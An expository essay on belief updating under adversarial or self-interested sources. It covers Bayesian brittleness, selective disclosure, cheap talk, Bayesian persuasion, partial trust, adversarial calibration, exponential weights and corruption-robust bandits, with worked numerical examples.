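Uncapped Bayesian updating can also be extremely sensitive to small errors in the agent's model. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives an example in which an agent observes one number, 0.5, to high precision and estimates the mean of the distribution it came from. In the agent's model, a parameter θ between 0 and 1 determines whether the distribution makes low or high numbers more likely, and the estimate is 0.5 by symmetry. A second model is identical except in a very narrow interval around 0.5, where the density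 is a billionth of its value in the first model for every θ below 0.999. The observation is now almost impossible unless θ is at least 0.999, so the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Reducing the density for every θ above 0.001 instead would move the estimate to nearly 0.

The two models are very close in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Owhadi and colleagues prove that most standard models with continuous data are this sensitive. Take any distance in total variation, however small, and any number of observations. If the data are measured precisely enough, then for almost any answer that was possible before the data came in, some model within that distance gives it. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World (2018)*, they show that fixing the prior distribution of the mean, the variance and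 any finite number of further moments does not remove this sensitivity.

An obvious objection is that someone has to place the gap after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that any analysis of worst-case priors does this, and that the instability is a by-product of learning. They consider a quantity whose prior value is at most 0.5, and let the models disagree with a reference distribution about the probability of each data point by a factor of up to g. The highest possible posterior value after n points is then

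1 / (1 + g^(−2n)).

If g is 1, the data can't favour any model, so the agent learns nothing and the bound stays at 0.5. If g is 1.1, the bound is 0.87 after 10 data points and 0.99 after 25.

The objection is stronger when the data are random, because a random observation would rarely land in a narrow gap. But an opponent who knows where the agent's model has such a gap can send a value from inside it.

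The theorems also depend on how one measures closeness, as Owhadi and colleagues acknowledge. A small total variation distance limits errors in the probabilities of events, but Bayes' rule uses the ratio of densities at the observed point, which can still change by any factor. Owhadi and colleagues also acknowledge that Bayesian methods are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. They point out that under relative entropy, a stricter measure, sensitivity still grows without limit as data accumulate.

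Coarser conditioning addresses the cause more directly. If the agent records only which of ten equally likely ranges each observation falls in, an error of 0.001 in total variation can change the probability of a range by no more than 1%. Over 1,000 observations, though, factors of 1.01 can multiply to about 21,000, so the agent must also stop small errors from accumulating. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior limits both the effect of each error and their accumulation if the agent uses a suitable distance, such as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For large samples, the weight of each hypothesis is then proportional to its prior times e^(−αD), where D is its distance from the data. With an average tolerance of 0.01 (α = 100), a model error of 0.001 changes the odds between any two hypotheses by at most 22%, however much data there is. The tempering shortcut is less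 reliable because, with one observation and α = 1,250, the exponent on the likelihood is 0.999, so the gap around 0.5 would have almost its full effect.

### Surprising evidence that is true

All these methods make an agent slower to learn from genuine evidence that is strong or unexpected. In Huber's test with a 10% budget, the agent needs five strong reports to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, instead of the two it would need without the cap. The tempered posterior for the coin never becomes more certain than about 1,250 tosses would justify, even after a million genuine ones.

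Protection against an opponent requires the most extra data when the best evidence is rare. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct a case in which one kind of report proves H, because it never occurs if H is false, but it makes up only 2e of the reports if H is true. The frequencies of the other reports differ only slightly between the two cases. If e = 0.001 and there is no opponent, an agent can wait for the decisive report, and about 1,150 reports are enough to keep its two error rates below 10% in total. An opponent who can replace one report in a thousand can remove half of the decisive reports if H is true and insert equally many if H is false. The decisive report is then almost useless as evidence, and the agent needs about 42,000 reports to reach the same accuracy from the weak evidence.

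Filters have the same difficulty with sudden changes. Duran-Martin and colleagues list unexpected jumps in the tracked quantity among the limitations of their method. Suppose the true temperature in the earlier example jumps by 7.5 degrees. Ignoring noise in the readings, the ordinary filter comes within a degree of the new value after three readings, and the weighted filter after eight. The filter with a threshold of 3 degrees discards nearly every reading from then on, as it did after the opponent had led it away from the true temperature.

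## What should an agent believe when the source has a stake in the answer?

An agent that caps the influence of every report treats a salesman's claim and a thermometer's reading alike. If it knows what the salesman wants, it can do better by comparing what he would say if his product were good with what he would say if it were bad. Economists have worked out what a listener can learn this way, depending on what the source wants, knows and can hide.

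### True facts that someone selected

The essay *Deception by cherry picking* describes a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. Someone tosses it 2,000 times and shows the agent 100 of the tosses, of which 70 are heads. If he picked them at random, each head counts 2 to 1 in favour of 2/3 and each tail counts 2 to 1 against it. The likelihood ratio is then

2⁷⁰ × (1/2)³⁰ = 2⁴⁰,

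or about a trillion to one.

Now suppose the agent knows that the reporter wants it to believe in 2/3 and will show 70 heads and 30 tails whenever he can. Even if the true probability is 1/3, 2,000 tosses produce about 667 heads, give or take 21, so he will almost certainly have enough. The ratio becomes

P(he shows 70 heads and 30 tails | 2/3) / P(he shows 70 heads and 30 tails | 1/3) ≈ 1/1 = 1,

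and the agent learns almost nothing.

The reporter's freedom to choose which tosses to report destroys the evidence. There are about 2⁵⁶⁸ ways to pick 100 tosses out of 2,000, but only 1,901 runs of 100 consecutive tosses. If the true probability of heads is 1/3, the chance that any of those runs contains 70 or more heads is less than one in six billion. If it is 2/3, such a run almost certainly exists. A consecutive run with 70 heads is therefore very strong evidence for 2/3, even if a hostile reporter searched for it. The essay conjectures, but does not prove, that in general the agent should subtract the length of the shortest description of the sample from the logarithm of the naive ratio.

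A reporter with plenty of data can deceive more convincingly. In the model that Gao describes in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, the reporter's best strategy is to drop observations until the rest look like natural data from a better state of the world. With 667 heads and 1,333 tails, the reporter can show all the heads and 333 of the tails, which look like 1,000 honest tosses of a better coin, one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. An agent that knows there were 2,000 tosses will ask for the rest. An agent that doesn't know can still set a burden of proof, a minimum number of tosses it must see before it accepts the claim, as the receiver does in an earlier version of the paper, *Inference under Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022). Faking a given number of tosses of the better coin takes about twice as many tosses of the worse one, so a high enough minimum stops most deceivers.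 It also turns away honest reporters who have little data, and a deceiver with a great deal of data can still meet it.

Selection can improve evidence if the agent knows about it. Suppose a researcher takes ten readings, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and reports only the highest. That reading is 1.54 too high on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.59. An agent that subtracts 1.54 gets a better estimate than it would from one reading picked at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that the effect depends on the shape of the noise. If the errors have a long upper tail, as in an exponential distribution, the highest of ten readings varies more than a random one, and the agent loses accuracy even though it knows about the selection.

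### When silence is bad news

Three standard models of communication with a sender who has a stake in the answer differ in whether the receiver can verify the sender's statements and whether the sender can commit in advance. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) varies both in a single experimental design. In disclosure models, the sender may withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981.

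For example, a seller has a laboratory certificate that grades his product from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. The agent will pay in proportion to the grade it expects.

1. If every seller stayed silent, the agent would expect a grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates.
2. The remaining sellers would have an average grade of 2, so a seller with a 3 would show his too.
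3. The average would then be 1.5, so a seller with a 2 would also do better by showing his certificate.

Only sellers with the lowest grade have no reason to speak, and the agent should treat silence as a 1.

This argument assumes that showing the certificate is free, that every seller wants the agent's estimate to be as high as possible, and that the agent knows the seller has a certificate. If half of all sellers never had their product tested, sellers with a 1 or 2 can stay silent and pass as untested, and the agent should expect a grade of about 2.6 from a silent seller. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, trace the study of uncertainty about whether a seller has evidence to a 1985 paper by Dye. An agent can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a specific record that the seller must have, such as a test required by law.

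In the experiment in *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, senders revealed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. Unless receivers had repeated feedback, they were not suspicious enough of senders who said nothing.

### Claims that nobody can check

Cheap talk is communication in which lying carries no penalty and the receiver cannot verify the message. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other's strategy, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth.

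Suppose a contractor knows how many hours a job needs, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The agent wants to approve exactly that number, but the contractor wants 10 hours more. If the agent believed exact figures, the contractor would always add 10. But he can credibly say "short" for jobs under 30 hours and "long" for the rest. The agent then approves 15 hours for a short job and 65 for a long one. A contractor whose job needs exactly 30 hours would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he has no preference between the two answers. Anyone with a shorter job does better by saying "short", and anyone with a longer job does better by saying "long".

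The categories become finer as the two sides' interests converge. If the contractor wants only 1 extra hour, he can credibly use up to seven categories. If he wants 25 or more, he can't credibly communicate anything, and the agent should approve 50 hours whatever he says. There is also always an equilibrium in which the agent ignores him, so shared interests don't guarantee communication.

*Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which senders saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent receivers a message about it. Receivers did best by choosing the true number, while senders wanted them to choose a number higher than the truth by a gap of 0, 1 or 2. With a gap of 2, the only equilibrium is for receivers to ignore the message and choose 3. In practice, senders exaggerated, but their messages still rose with the true number, and receivers believed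 them more than they should have. A wider gap reduced the information that got through, as the theory predicts.

### An investigation designed to convict

A sender who never lies or hides a result can still influence a receiver who makes no mistakes. In the main example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge also knows what the prosecutor chose to investigate, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

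His best investigation always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and does so for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, this gives:

| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

After a "guilty" report, the probability of guilt is 50%. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts. So she convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. If the investigation had revealed the whole truth, she would have convicted only 30%.

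The judge's beliefs are correct on average, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule puts no other restriction on the sender, so he can produce any distribution of beliefs whose average equals the prior. The prosecutor gains because a belief just high enough for a conviction is as useful to him as certainty, so he uses no evidence to make the judge surer than that. The judge gains nothing, because she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, just as she would by acquitting everyone.

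The judge could get better evidence by committing to a stricter standard. If she convicts only when guilt is at least 90% probable, the prosecutor can mislabel no more than 3.3 of the 70 innocent defendants as guilty, and she decides almost 97 of the 100 cases correctly. An agent could use the same approach with a seller who chooses which tests to run. The standard is hard to keep when a report makes guilt, say, 70% probable, because convicting would be the better choice in that case.

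The prosecutor's commitment to report everything is also a strong assumption. Dai and colleagues cite a count of 4,209 clinical trials whose sponsors had to report results to the US regulator within a year. Only 41% met the deadline. In their model, the sender can run further experiments privately and hide the results. If the receiver knows how many experiments the sender can run, the sender loses nothing, because he can run that many worthless experiments and show every outcome to prove he hid none.

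A seller can be worse off if the buyer doesn't know what tests he has run. Suppose she buys some of a drug if she thinks there is a 50% chance it works, and more if she puts the chance above 2/3. After an experiment that leaves her at 50%, he would like to test further and reveal only good news. She knows this, so she becomes suspicious when no further news arrives. The prosecutor doesn't have this problem, because a "guilty" report already gets him the conviction and no further evidence could help him after an "innocent" one.

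### Can listening make an agent worse off?

In a zero-sum game, one side gains whatever the other loses. If the opponent controls the whole message and the agent can't check it, the message carries no information in equilibrium, so the agent may as well ignore it. Crawford explains that if the message were informative, the agent would use it to do better at the opponent's expense, so the opponent would rather send something uninformative.

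An agent that models the opponent correctly does no worse on average by listening to the messages than by ignoring them, even if the opponent controls only some of them. The agent could always keep its prior, so its best response must have at least as high an expected score. This average is over the agent's own prior, and listening can still leave it worse off in individual cases.

The guarantee fails if the agent has the wrong model. Suppose H has a 50% chance of being true, and an honest source is right 80% of the time. With some probability, an opponent who knows the truth writes the report instead. The agent's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the truth, so an agent that ignores every report always loses 1 bit.

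| Chance that the opponent writes the report | Average loss if the agent knows this chance | Average loss if it assumes an honest source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| 30% | 0.99 | 1.20 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.36 |

Above about 17%, the trusting agent would do better to ignore the source. It calculates correctly but uses the wrong likelihoods. At 40%, an opponent who always lied would make the reports wrong more often than right, and an informed agent could gain by believing the opposite of each report. The opponent's best strategy against an informed agent is therefore to tell the truth just often enough to make the reports worthless.

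### Deception that looks like noise

An opponent can also hide among random events. In Noor and Payró's *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (2026), a prey listens to a forest in which nature makes a sound with a fixed probability in each period, independently of the past. If there is a predator, he can step whenever nature makes a sound, and the prey can't hear the difference. He can also step during a silence, but this adds a sound. Each step improves his chance of capturing the prey, and he can wait as long as he likes. The prey can stay vigilant, which is safe but takes effort, or relax.

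If the prey's initial suspicion is low enough for it to relax, the predator can hide by stepping only when nature makes a sound. The forest then sounds exactly as it would without the predator, so no test of the sounds can reveal the difference. Noor and Payró compare this to a company that quietly buys a rival's shares amid ordinary trading. When LVMH tried to take over Hermès, it bought 4.9% at a time, because French law required disclosure above 5%. The attempt failed after Hermès noticed how little of its stock was trading.

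If the prey is more suspicious, the predator may need to reassure it first. Suppose nature makes a sound half the time, and the prey initially thinks danger is 50% likely and relaxes once it thinks danger is at most 20% likely. In the equilibrium that calms the prey fastest, the predator at first steps 75% of the time when nature is silent, so a forest with a predator makes a sound with probability 87.5%. Silence is then four times as likely in a safe forest, so hearing it once lowers the prey's estimate of danger to 20%. After that, the predator steps only when nature makes a sound.

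If the first period brings a sound rather than silence, suspicion rises to 64%. The deceiver must then make silence even rarer so that the next silence is reassuring enough. As a streak of sounds continues, the probability of another sound rises from 87.5% to 92.9%, 96.2% and 98.0%, whereas in a safe forest it stays at 50%. A streak that becomes more likely to continue as it grows is therefore a sign of deception.

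An agent could look for such streaks in a series of favourable reports, but their absence would not show that the source is honest. A predator leaves no trace if the prey trusts him from the start, and in this example he stops producing streaks after the first silence. The test also assumes that natural events are independent, so long streaks would be much weaker evidence in a market where prices or reviews come in waves anyway.

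### Trusting a source partly

An agent that can't work out an opponent's strategy in this much detail can still allow for the possibility of one. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, let σ be the way a source supposedly produces its reports, ρ an alternative explanation, and τ the agent's trust in σ. The agent then applies Bayes' rule with

P(report | state) = τσ(report | state) + (1 − τ)ρ(report | state).

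The earlier calculation, in which five agreeing reports might have had a single author, has the same form. Noor and Yang show that an agent must update this way if it drops the condition that only the ratios between likelihoods matter but keeps their other conditions for Bayesian updating. A partly trusting agent's update also depends on how rare the report was.

In their example, a family member asks for money by text with probability 2/3 if he needs it and 1/3 if he doesn't. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. In both cases, a request is twice as likely if the person needs the money. If the agent also allows a 0.1% chance that the sender is a scammer, who always asks, this ratio stays almost exactly 2 for the family member but falls to 1.09 for the acquaintance. If the agent starts with even odds that the acquaintance needs money, receiving the text lowers its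 probability that the sender is genuine from 99.9% to 13%.

This kind of caution can reinforce what the agent already believes. Suppose it is 90% sure of H and thinks a source is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or no better than a coin toss. A report for H raises its belief to 94%, and a report against H lowers it to 83%. If the source really is right 80% of the time, the agent's average belief after a report is 91.4%, when it should still be 90%. This happens because contrary reports lower the agent's trust in the source, so it discounts them more than reports that support H.

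The method also requires a good guess at ρ. In one of Noor and Yang's cases, a dishonest sender always gives the report that supports his preferred answer, and ρ describes him well. But if the agent comes to see the other report as the favourable one, the sender will switch to it, and the old ρ will no longer describe him.

### When each side models the other

Crawford uses two stories to illustrate the danger of guessing an opponent's strategy. Before D-Day, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary to suggest an attack on Calais. The Germans overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao expects a trick, concludes that the road is safe, and walks into the ambush. In both cases the deceiver had guessed how the target would reason,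 although the Germans may have been too trusting and Cao Cao was too suspicious.

The same regress arises with the contractor who wants 10 extra hours. If the agent believes him, he adds 10. If the agent subtracts 10, he adds 20, and if it subtracts 20, he adds 30. The agent can't work out from the messages how much to subtract. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, most people's choices fitted one to three steps of this reasoning.

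Failing to reason far enough is costly even when nobody sends a message, because an offer is also evidence. Crawford describes a betting game in which three states are equally likely. Player 1 learns whether the state is C, and player 2 learns whether it is A. Either can pass and receive 10. If both bet, they receive:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

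If player 2 knows only that the state is B or C, player 2 should pass, even though betting would pay 17.5 on average if player 1 accepted in both states. Player 1 should refuse to bet when the state is A or B, because player 2 would never accept in A and the bet would take place only in B, where player 1 gets 5. Player 1 should therefore accept only in C, where player 2 gets 5. No bet should ever take place, yet half of the subjects chose to bet.

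Knowing how opponents usually think can help an agent exploit them, but it may mislead the agent about a particular opponent. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models a mix of fully rational players and players who stop reasoning after a few steps. When rational players are common, messages don't affect the outcome. When they are rare, a rational sender chooses the lie that works on the most common kind of receiver. A rational receiver may fall for it too, because the response that works best against most senders fails against a rational one.

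The essay *Formalizing Deception* argues that an agent becomes harder to deceive repeatedly if it learns the truth after each decision, provided that its opponents' behaviour has some connection with the truth. But an opponent can exploit this learning. Crawford mentions a 1985 model by Sobel in which an enemy tells the truth until the stakes are high enough, then lies, relying on his good reputation to be believed.

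In a zero-sum game, the agent can avoid the regress by choosing the response with the best worst-case result. Suppose it knows that the opponent writes 10% of the reports in the example with the 80% accurate source. If it always gives a reported answer a probability of 72%, its average loss is at most 0.86 bits, whatever the opponent expects it to do. If the opponent lies less often than he could, the loss is lower. But this strategy doesn't take full advantage of a clumsy or half-honest opponent, whose reports deserve more weight.

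To respond this way, the agent needs to know the 10% figure and how accurate the honest source is, but it doesn't need to predict the opponent's reasoning. With the contractor, whose interests partly match the agent's, it also needs to know how many extra hours he wants. These facts are easier to establish than a chain of guesses about guesses, but an opponent has good reason to hide them.

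## What can an agent guarantee if it assumes nothing about the source?

Suppose an agent bets on coin tosses, winning $2 for each correct call and losing $1 for each wrong one. The agent is sure that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads. After n tosses with h heads, it estimates this chance as (h + ½)/(n + 1) and calls the likelier side, or heads if both are equally likely. But the tosser can make the coin land as he likes, and he knows how the agent reasons. The agent first calls heads, so he makes the coin land tails. The estimate falls to 25%, the agent calls tails, and he makes the coin land heads. The coin keeps alternating, the estimate approaches 50%, and the agent loses every round. After 1,000 rounds it has lost $1,000 but still expects to gain 50 cents on the next bet, so it would keep betting even if it could quit.

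If the tosser must set the coin before he hears the call, the agent can do much better by calling at random. Whatever the tosser does, the agent is right half the time and gains 50 cents a round on average. This agent needs no model of the tosser, whereas the safest response to a source that sometimes lies required knowing how often an opponent writes the report. Online learning is the study of methods like this, whose guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks round by round after watching everything the agent has done.

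### Calibrated forecasts against any opponent

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which it forecasts 30%, and likewise for every other figure it uses. Let n(p) be the number of days with forecast p, and m(p) the number of those days on which it rained. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, define the calibration error over T days as

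the sum, over all forecasts p, of |m(p) − p × n(p)|.

Dividing by T gives the average gap between forecast and frequency.

No deterministic rule can keep this gap small against an opponent. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives a counterexample in which the opponent keeps the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50% and makes it rain otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points, however long the agent learns.

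To keep an agent from being calibrated, an opponent has to know its forecasts in advance, and he can calculate them if the agent follows a deterministic rule. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that an agent can be calibrated against any opponent if it picks its forecasts partly at random and the opponent cannot see the current pick. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof.

1. Suppose the agent knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomising he does. It could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest value on a grid. Over enough days these forecasts would be calibrated.
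2. Every strategy of the opponent therefore has a good reply.
3. With a fixed number of days and a finite grid, the game is finite. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that a single randomised strategy does well against every opponent.

The proof also shows that N³ days are enough for an expected average gap of at most 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for a gap of 10 percentage points and a million days for a gap of one point. Hart reports that journals rejected Foster and Vohra's result many times on the ground that it "cannot be true". It was published seven years after their technical report.

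Hart's argument doesn't include a method for choosing forecasts, but simple methods exist. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) builds on one by Foster. The agent uses only the forecasts 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%. If the frequency of rain after any of these forecasts is within 5 points of the forecast itself, the agent makes that forecast. Otherwise, it must have rained too often after one forecast and too seldom after the next one up, because rain can't be too rare on the 5% days or too common on the 95% days. For example, it might have rained on 45% of the "35%" days and on 35% of the "45%" days. A forecast of 45% will then improve the record if tomorrow is wet, and a forecast of 35% will improve it if tomorrow is dry. The agent picks one of the two at random, so the opponent can't tell which weather would do damage.

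Gupta and Ramdas replace the random pick with an interval. If the agent announces "35% to 45%", its forecast is scored as 45% on a wet day and 35% on a dry one. Either outcome improves the agent's record, even though the opponent knows the whole forecast. With ten grid values, the average gap exceeds 5 points by at most 10/T, or one point after 1,000 days. With random picks, no method can make this excess shrink faster than about 1/√T in general. The faster rate depends on lenient scoring, which always uses the end of the interval nearer to what happened.

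A fixed grid limits what randomising can achieve. V'yugin shows that an opponent who knows how likely the agent is to make each pick, but not which pick it makes, can keep bringing the average gap back to at least a quarter of the grid's spacing. For a grid with steps of 10 points, that is 2.5 points.

### Grouping similar forecasts

Ordinary calibration treats 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives an example of the effect. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% has no calibration error. Adding a different tiny amount to each forecast raises the error to the order of T, the number of forecasts, because each forecast is then compared only with that day's outcome.

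Smooth calibration error pools nearby forecasts, and an agent can keep it low without randomising. Against the opponent who contradicts every forecast, the agent can alternate between just under 50% and just over. It rains after all of the lower forecasts and none of the higher ones, so it rains on about half the days overall. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) points out that such forecasts stay calibrated even if the opponent sees each one before acting. Randomising doesn't give that protection to an agent that has to publish its forecasts.

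The opponent can still force a larger error than noise does. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, the agent can adjust its forecasts slightly to cancel past errors, and its smooth error grows no faster than a power of log T. Ji and Gu found an opponent who prevents this by making rain more likely when it has already rained more often than the agent forecast. The agent can then cancel the old error only by forecasting a chance of rain that is too high even for the new odds, which adds error to its high forecasts. Against this opponent, every forecaster's smooth error is at least of order √T, and known methods achieve that rate. The limit holds even if the opponent must fix the weather before the first day, provided he knows the agent's method, so the agent can't avoid it by hiding its forecasts.

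The best rate for ordinary calibration against an opponent is still unknown. Ji and Gu cite a lower bound of order T^0.544. Dai and Fishelson's method achieves T^0.663, the first stated exponent below the 2/3 that follows from Foster and Vohra's work.

### What a calibrated forecast is worth

An agent can guarantee calibration while knowing nothing about the weather, so its calibration does not show that it knows anything. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) imagine that it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first forecaster's predictions help people decide whether to take an umbrella.

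The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the expert and 0.25 for the other. It is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part, which measures how much the weather varies among days with the same forecast. A forecaster who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones is badly calibrated but scores 0.0625, far better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. The agent can easily correct this miscalibration by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast, so "75%" soon becomes 100%. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this lowers any forecaster's Brier score by at least its calibration part, whatever the weather.

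An agent choosing between sources should therefore give little weight to a good calibration record, since an opponent could produce one by running the same procedure.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts will, in the long run, do at least about as well as someone who acts on the overall frequency of rain, whatever their goals. It also gives a forecasting method that offers this protection without full calibration, with a shortfall of order √T over T forecasts.

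Smooth calibration protects only agents whose actions change gradually with the forecast. The coin bettor's estimates alternated between exactly 50% and slightly less, and the coin landed heads on half of the tosses, so the estimates were well calibrated when similar ones were grouped. The bettor still lost every bet because its call switched abruptly at 50%.

### Keeping up with the best expert

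Suppose now that the agent has N experts, which may be forecasters, other programs or fixed rules such as "always call heads". In each round it follows one expert and then learns every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight.

The obvious method is to follow whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far. It works very well when losses are random, because the leader changes only a few times. But *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) describes two experts for which it fails. The first has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the second has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and both continue to alternate. From the second round on, the expert in the lead always has a loss of 1. Over 10,000 rounds the agent loses nearly 10,000, while either expert alone loses about 5,000.

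The exponential-weights method follows expert i with probability proportional to

exp(−ηLᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate. A small η makes the agent change its mind slowly. In the two-expert example, with η = 0.024, the leader's probability never exceeds about 50.3%, and the agent's regret is about 30 instead of 5,000.

The general bound comes from tracking W, the average of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all experts. If the best expert's total loss is L*, then W is at least exp(−ηL*)/N at the end. Meanwhile, a round in which the agent's expected loss is x multiplies W by at most exp(−ηx + η²/8). Putting the two together gives

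regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to each new loss. They are equal when η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound is then

regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2).

For 10,000 rounds and 10 experts, η is 0.043 and the regret is at most about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round. With 1,000 experts, the regret is at most 186. No method can guarantee substantially less. An agent that doesn't know T in advance can lower η as it goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves that the agent's regret is then at most √(T ln N), which is 152 for 10,000 rounds and 10 experts.

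The coin bettor can use the method with "heads" and "tails" as its two experts. One of them is right at least half the time, so it gains at least $5,000 over 10,000 tosses. A win and a loss differ by $3, which triples the bound to $177. The agent therefore gains at least $4,823 on average against a tosser who sets the coin before each call. If nobody sets the coin and it lands heads 80% of the time, the agent gains at least $13,823 on average, while calling at random would still gain only $5,000.

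### Bayes' rule with a slower learning rate

Exponential weights closely resemble Bayesian updating. As de Rooij and colleagues note, if an expert's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the outcome, and η is 1, then the weights are exactly the experts' posterior probabilities. A smaller η has the same effect as tempering the likelihood, so at η = 0.043, 10,000 rounds count as about 429. In the coarsened posterior, the effective number of observations never exceeds a fixed limit, but with exponential weights it keeps growing in proportion to √T.

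For logarithmic loss, the ηT/8 term disappears, so the agent does not need to update more slowly. Ordinary Bayesian updating then has a regret of at most ln N (2.3 for 10 experts) against any sequence, however many rounds there are. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (2018) points out that the estimate (h + ½)/(n + 1) is exponential weights with η = 1, applied to every possible bias of the coin.

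The bettor that lost every round still had a worst-case guarantee. Over 10,000 alternating tosses, its logarithmic loss is about 7 bits more than the 10,000 bits it would lose by always predicting with the best fixed bias. But the best fixed bias is 50%, which doesn't help predict the next toss, and the guarantee doesn't cover money lost on bets. An agent should choose its learning rate for the loss it cares about.

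### When the agent sees only its own reward

In a bandit problem, the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose. When rewards are random, rules such as UCB keep regret over T rounds to the order of (log T)/Δ for each inferior arm, where Δ is the best arm's advantage over it. When an opponent sets the rewards of K arms, the best possible guarantee is regret of order √(KT). With two arms, an advantage of 0.1 and ten million rounds, the two bounds are about 160 and 4,500, ignoring constants.

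Random rewards can cause the larger regret even without a clever opponent. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) note in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* that the proof of the √(KT) limit uses random rewards from arms whose averages differ by only √(K/T), so the agent barely has time to tell them apart. An adaptive opponent can also defeat UCB outright, as the attack on its early rewards showed.

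"Best of both worlds" methods achieve roughly the log T rate if the rewards are random and the √T rate if an opponent sets them, without knowing which is the case. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) shows how to turn many existing methods designed for opponents into methods of this kind. The agent works in stages, each with one arm as the candidate for best. If the agent has chosen another arm at least half the time, and the stage is at least twice as long as the previous one, it starts a new stage with that arm as the candidate. When the rewards are random, the agent soon settles on the right candidate and rarely has to test the others.

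Most real data lie between these extremes. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives the example of a bot that repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a certain ad but never clicks on it, to make a competitor's ad look better. In the paper's model, rewards between 0 and 1 are drawn at random, and an opponent can then alter them. The total corruption C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the opponent makes to any arm's reward in that round.

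Their agent runs several copies of a learning method at different speeds. If C is 1,000 and the agent consults a copy in only one round in a thousand, that copy is exposed to a corruption of about 1 on average. The fast copies learn quickly when there is little tampering, and the slow ones can correct them by removing an arm that a fast copy still favours. The agent doesn't need to know C, but tampering multiplies its usual regret by about KC.

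Gupta and colleagues reduced this to an added regret of order KC with a method called BARBAR. The agent works in periods, each about four times as long as the last, and judges the arms only by their rewards in the previous period. It tries worse-looking arms less often but never drops them for good, so early tampering can't mislead it for long. With ten arms and ten million rounds, a corruption of up to about 1,000 leaves its regret at the same order as in the hardest case without tampering. But the published constants are large. In this example, with a 5% risk of failure, the agent spends about 108,000 rounds in the first period alone, trying all ten arms equally often.

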